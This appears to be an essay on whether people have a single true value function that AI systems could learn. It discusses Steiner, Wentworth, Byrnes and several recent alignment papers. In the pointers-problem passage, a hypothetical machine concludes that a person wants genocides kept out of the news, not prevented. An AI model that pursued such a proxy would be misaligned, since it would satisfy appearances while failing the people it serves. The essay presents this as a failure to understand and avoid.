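One of Steiner's examples is a machine that has ten models of somebody's taste in food and is looking for the best meal. Nine models rate a strange new dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Suppose that all ten also rate a familiar stew at 8. The machine's choice depends on how it combines the ratings:

| Rule | Strange dish | Familiar stew |
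|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 101.8 | 8 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 8 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 8 |

If exactly one of the ten models is true and the machine has no idea which, averaging is the standard way to decide. Each model then has one chance in ten of being right, and a tenth of 1,000 outweighs everything else. But if none of them is true, 101.8 is just a blend of ten descriptions, nine of which say that the dish is bad, and doesn't estimate any true value. The person may well prefer the machine to choose meals on which the descriptions agree, such as the stew, which either of the cautious rules would pick. So whether a true target exists can affect which meal the machine should choose.

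Steiner goes too far in thinking that this caution makes no sense for someone who believes in one true model. A believer could doubt the tenth model, and if she gives it less than about a 0.6 per cent chance of being true, with the other nine sharing the rest, averaging will favour the stew too. She could also insist that no meal scores more than 10, which would reduce the strange dish's average to 2.8. And a person who doesn't believe in a true model could still ask the machine to average, if that is how she wants it to treat her. But the believer needs evidence against the tenth model to reject the dish, whereas Steiner can reject it just because the models disagree so much.

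The cautious rules would also stop the machine from ever serving the dish, even if it were wonderful. With a meal, Ruth can taste a spoonful to find out whether it is. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if machines are inventing new technologies. A rule to avoid unfamiliar situations then gives little guidance.

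### Is the target missing or only hard to find?

Another commenter told Steiner that he had shown only that a person's values are difficult to infer, not that the person has none. Eighteenth-century thermometers disagreed, but we don't conclude from this that the bath had no temperature. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves write about a "true decomposition" that the observer can't identify.

The commenter is right that disagreement among models doesn't show that there is nothing to find. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't show it either, because it concerns only what people do, and two machines can behave alike while working differently inside. If Ruth's brain keeps track of how good things are and plans accordingly, she isn't indifferent to everything, even though the indifferent reading predicts her behavior perfectly. Steiner believes that even the exact state of her brain would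 leave room for different inferences, and that seems right about the harder questions. A scan might show that she enjoys the biscuits and also that she sincerely wants to stop, but it's difficult to see how it could show which of these matters more to her "true" values. This is a good reason to doubt that Ruth has a V that settles every comparison, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there are any facts about what she wants.

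The same commenter also objected that Goodhart's law, as people apply it to AI, is like an impossibility proof, where it helps to assume as much as possible in the other side's favour. If a machine that pursues a proxy does harm even when people have true values, the problem is unlikely to be easier when they don't. On this view, researchers may use V for the sake of argument without believing in it.

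This justifies using V to warn someone who believes in it. But it doesn't follow that the problem is at least as bad without V. The warning depends on V being a tiny target that a machine will almost certainly miss. If many readings of a person are acceptable, the target is larger, and somebody still has to define what counts as missing it. In reply, Steiner said he mainly opposed judging a machine by comparing its results with a person's actual utility function. He agreed that this leaves the big question of how to talk formally about misalignment without a unique standard.

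Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested a simpler way to put Steiner's point. People have many preferences, and these sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. For example, someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of five, wants both to save lives and to avoid killing. Byrnes finds this description more natural than saying that different models of one person disagree.

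Steiner accepted the rephrasing but didn't want to suggest a few dozen little agents bargaining inside a person's head. He pictures something more like ten thousand overlapping descriptions of the person. In Byrnes's version, the conflict is in Ruth, so a complete list of her preferences, conflicts included, could describe her correctly, whereas in Steiner's even the list depends on how somebody chooses to describe her. Byrnes's version is enough to explain why a machine can't maximise everything Ruth wants, and we give up less by accepting it.

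Another worry is that this approach still depends on V under another name. If there is a fact about which models of Ruth are reasonable, there is one correct set of models, just as there might be one correct set of weightings for judging GDP. If Ruth's meta-preferences determine which models are reasonable, the robot has to infer those too, and for that it needs a model of her. We could also ask, as Carlsmith did about idealised selves, why her opinions about her wants should count for more than the wants themselves.

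Steiner admits that his account refers to itself, and he accepts this. He argues that people can want a machine to reason about them in a particular way, with "no deep justification needed". A designer has to start somewhere, and even deciding to learn from Ruth rather than from the evolutionary process that produced her is a choice about whose values count. But the machine's conclusions depend on its starting point. Two robots with different first impressions of Ruth might settle on different readings of her, and under each reading, Ruth might approve of that robot's method. Relative Goodhart would show that the readings conflict, but we would need a further standard to say which robot had gone wrong, and Steiner doesn't claim to have one.

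### Trees and ghosts

Suppose instead that Ruth is perfectly rational and has a complete utility function. John Wentworth asks in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) what her values are about, and argues that there may still be no fact about how well an outcome satisfies them.

Suppose a machine shows Ruth pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country she rarely hears about. She ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one if the pictures don't show the genocide, but ranks it low if they show news reports of mass graves. The machine may then infer that she wants genocides to stay out of the news. This is a failure, because Ruth cares about what happens to people, not about her own estimate of it.

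So the machine should aim at the things themselves. But suppose Ruth also cares about the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. She wants them to be happy, and merely believing that they are wouldn't be enough for her.

Wentworth explains the problem in terms of latent variables, which are the things a person infers from what she sees and hears. Ruth doesn't perceive the exact state of a tree, let alone of a stranger's mind. She chooses whatever gives the highest expected value of u(X), where X stands for the things in her model of the world and the expectation is also based on that model. A machine with a better model can either use hers and share her mistakes about what will happen, or use its own, in which some of the X may not appear. Leaving gaps in her ranking wouldn't help, since the machine can't rank outcomes for ghosts, even partially, using a model that has no ghosts in it.

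Ruth's behaviour can't fill in what is missing. She cares about some people whose happiness she will never affect, so none of her choices will reveal how much she cares about them.

Wentworth distinguishes ghosts from things like trees. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the world, and even an alien with very different concepts could notice that you can learn about one tree by examining another. When Ruth wants the tree outside her window to live, her want refers to something real, and a machine that lets the tree die and shows her a photograph has failed. One reviewer of the post added that we can treat a person's picture of the world as a rough framework that she expects to fill in as she learns. Somebody who wanted clean water before chemists discovered its composition can still want it afterwards. It is less clear what remains of a person's wish for happy ghosts once she learns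 that there aren't any. She may start to care about something related, such as whether people remember the dead, but then she has partly decided what to care about next.

### Aligning machines without a single target

Researchers still often write as if each person had a value function, V. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function V(o) that assigns a value to every outcome o the person cares about. The machine must learn a copy of this function, V′, though the paper acknowledges that many values could fit the person's behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on AI alignment and concludes that researchers have paid too little attention to what human values are and whose values they mean.

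Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no consistent utility function can represent them completely. An engineer might respond by giving each value its own score. The machine could then discard every plan that another plan beats on one score without losing on the rest. But several plans will usually remain, and the machine has to choose one. According to the paper, weighing the values against each other brings back the common measure, picking at random gives up the claim to be following human values, and asking a person every time takes too much human effort.

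The objection to picking at random seems too strong. If a parent can't say whether music or fractions would be better for her daughter, a tutor who tosses a coin hasn't gone against the parent's values. Even if she weighs the two once, that doesn't show that one is always worth a fixed amount of the other. The problem arises when a machine settles thousands of such choices in the same direction, as in the paperclip case.

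Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that utility functions leave out too much, and suggest modelling decisions in three stages. For example, someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She first evaluates both countries by separate standards, such as freedom and security. She then combines these evaluations as far as she can, leaving gaps where she can't, and finally decides what to do.

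"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that a general-purpose AI system shouldn't aim at anybody's preferences, because preferences change and depend on the situation. It proposes that the system follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on these standards. If the standards get their authority from agreement, however, it matters who took part. People who were left out can say that the assistant fails by their standards even when it meets the agreed ones.

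In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) question what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the belief that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent, so they ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

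In their approach, a machine fails when it behaves inappropriately for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a program that helps comedians but unacceptable from one that answers questions about a broken printer. They want communities to shape the systems they use, systems to keep adapting to feedback, and many overlapping authorities to share control, so that no person or machine gains overwhelming power.

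Leibo and colleagues argue that some disagreement is permanent because people go on disagreeing when they have more education, information and time to think. This counts against quick convergence, but nobody has yet observed people under the ideal conditions that the axiom describes. Communities with cruel norms are a harder problem, since a machine that helped a slaveholder run his plantation would have followed the norms of his community. Leibo and colleagues say that they don't accept just anything, and point to widely shared condemnations of acts such as war crimes. They regard these condemnations as products of history that people have practical reasons to defend. They can therefore condemn the plantation, but only by a standard that its owner could reject.

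Two papers try to define misalignment without identifying the correct values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats alignment as a relation between a system and whatever target somebody has specified, which people can in principle test. It separates choosing the target from finding out what people want and from keeping up as their wants change. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that misalignment tends to arise when someone has given the machine the wrong objective, or when the machine and the people it acts for have different information. Calling an objective wrong still requires a standard, but the standard can be what those particular people were trying to achieve, as with the bounty in Hanoi.

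Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that this tolerance is dangerous because some values lead to failed states, extreme inequality and political breakdown. They conclude that developers should not train AI systems to share whatever values people happen to have. They want every system to meet a minimum set of objective goals, namely competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that minimum, systems may differ widely in how they trade one legitimate value against another. This is still not a complete V, since it leaves those trade-offs open.

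Accuracy is an easy part of the floor to accept, because it is useful to people with very different aims. A Buddhist and a libertarian both want the right train times. Lawfulness is more doubtful as an objective goal, because laws differ and some are terrible. A United States law of 1850 required people in free states to help return those who had escaped from slavery, so a lawful machine in Boston would have had to help the slave-catchers.
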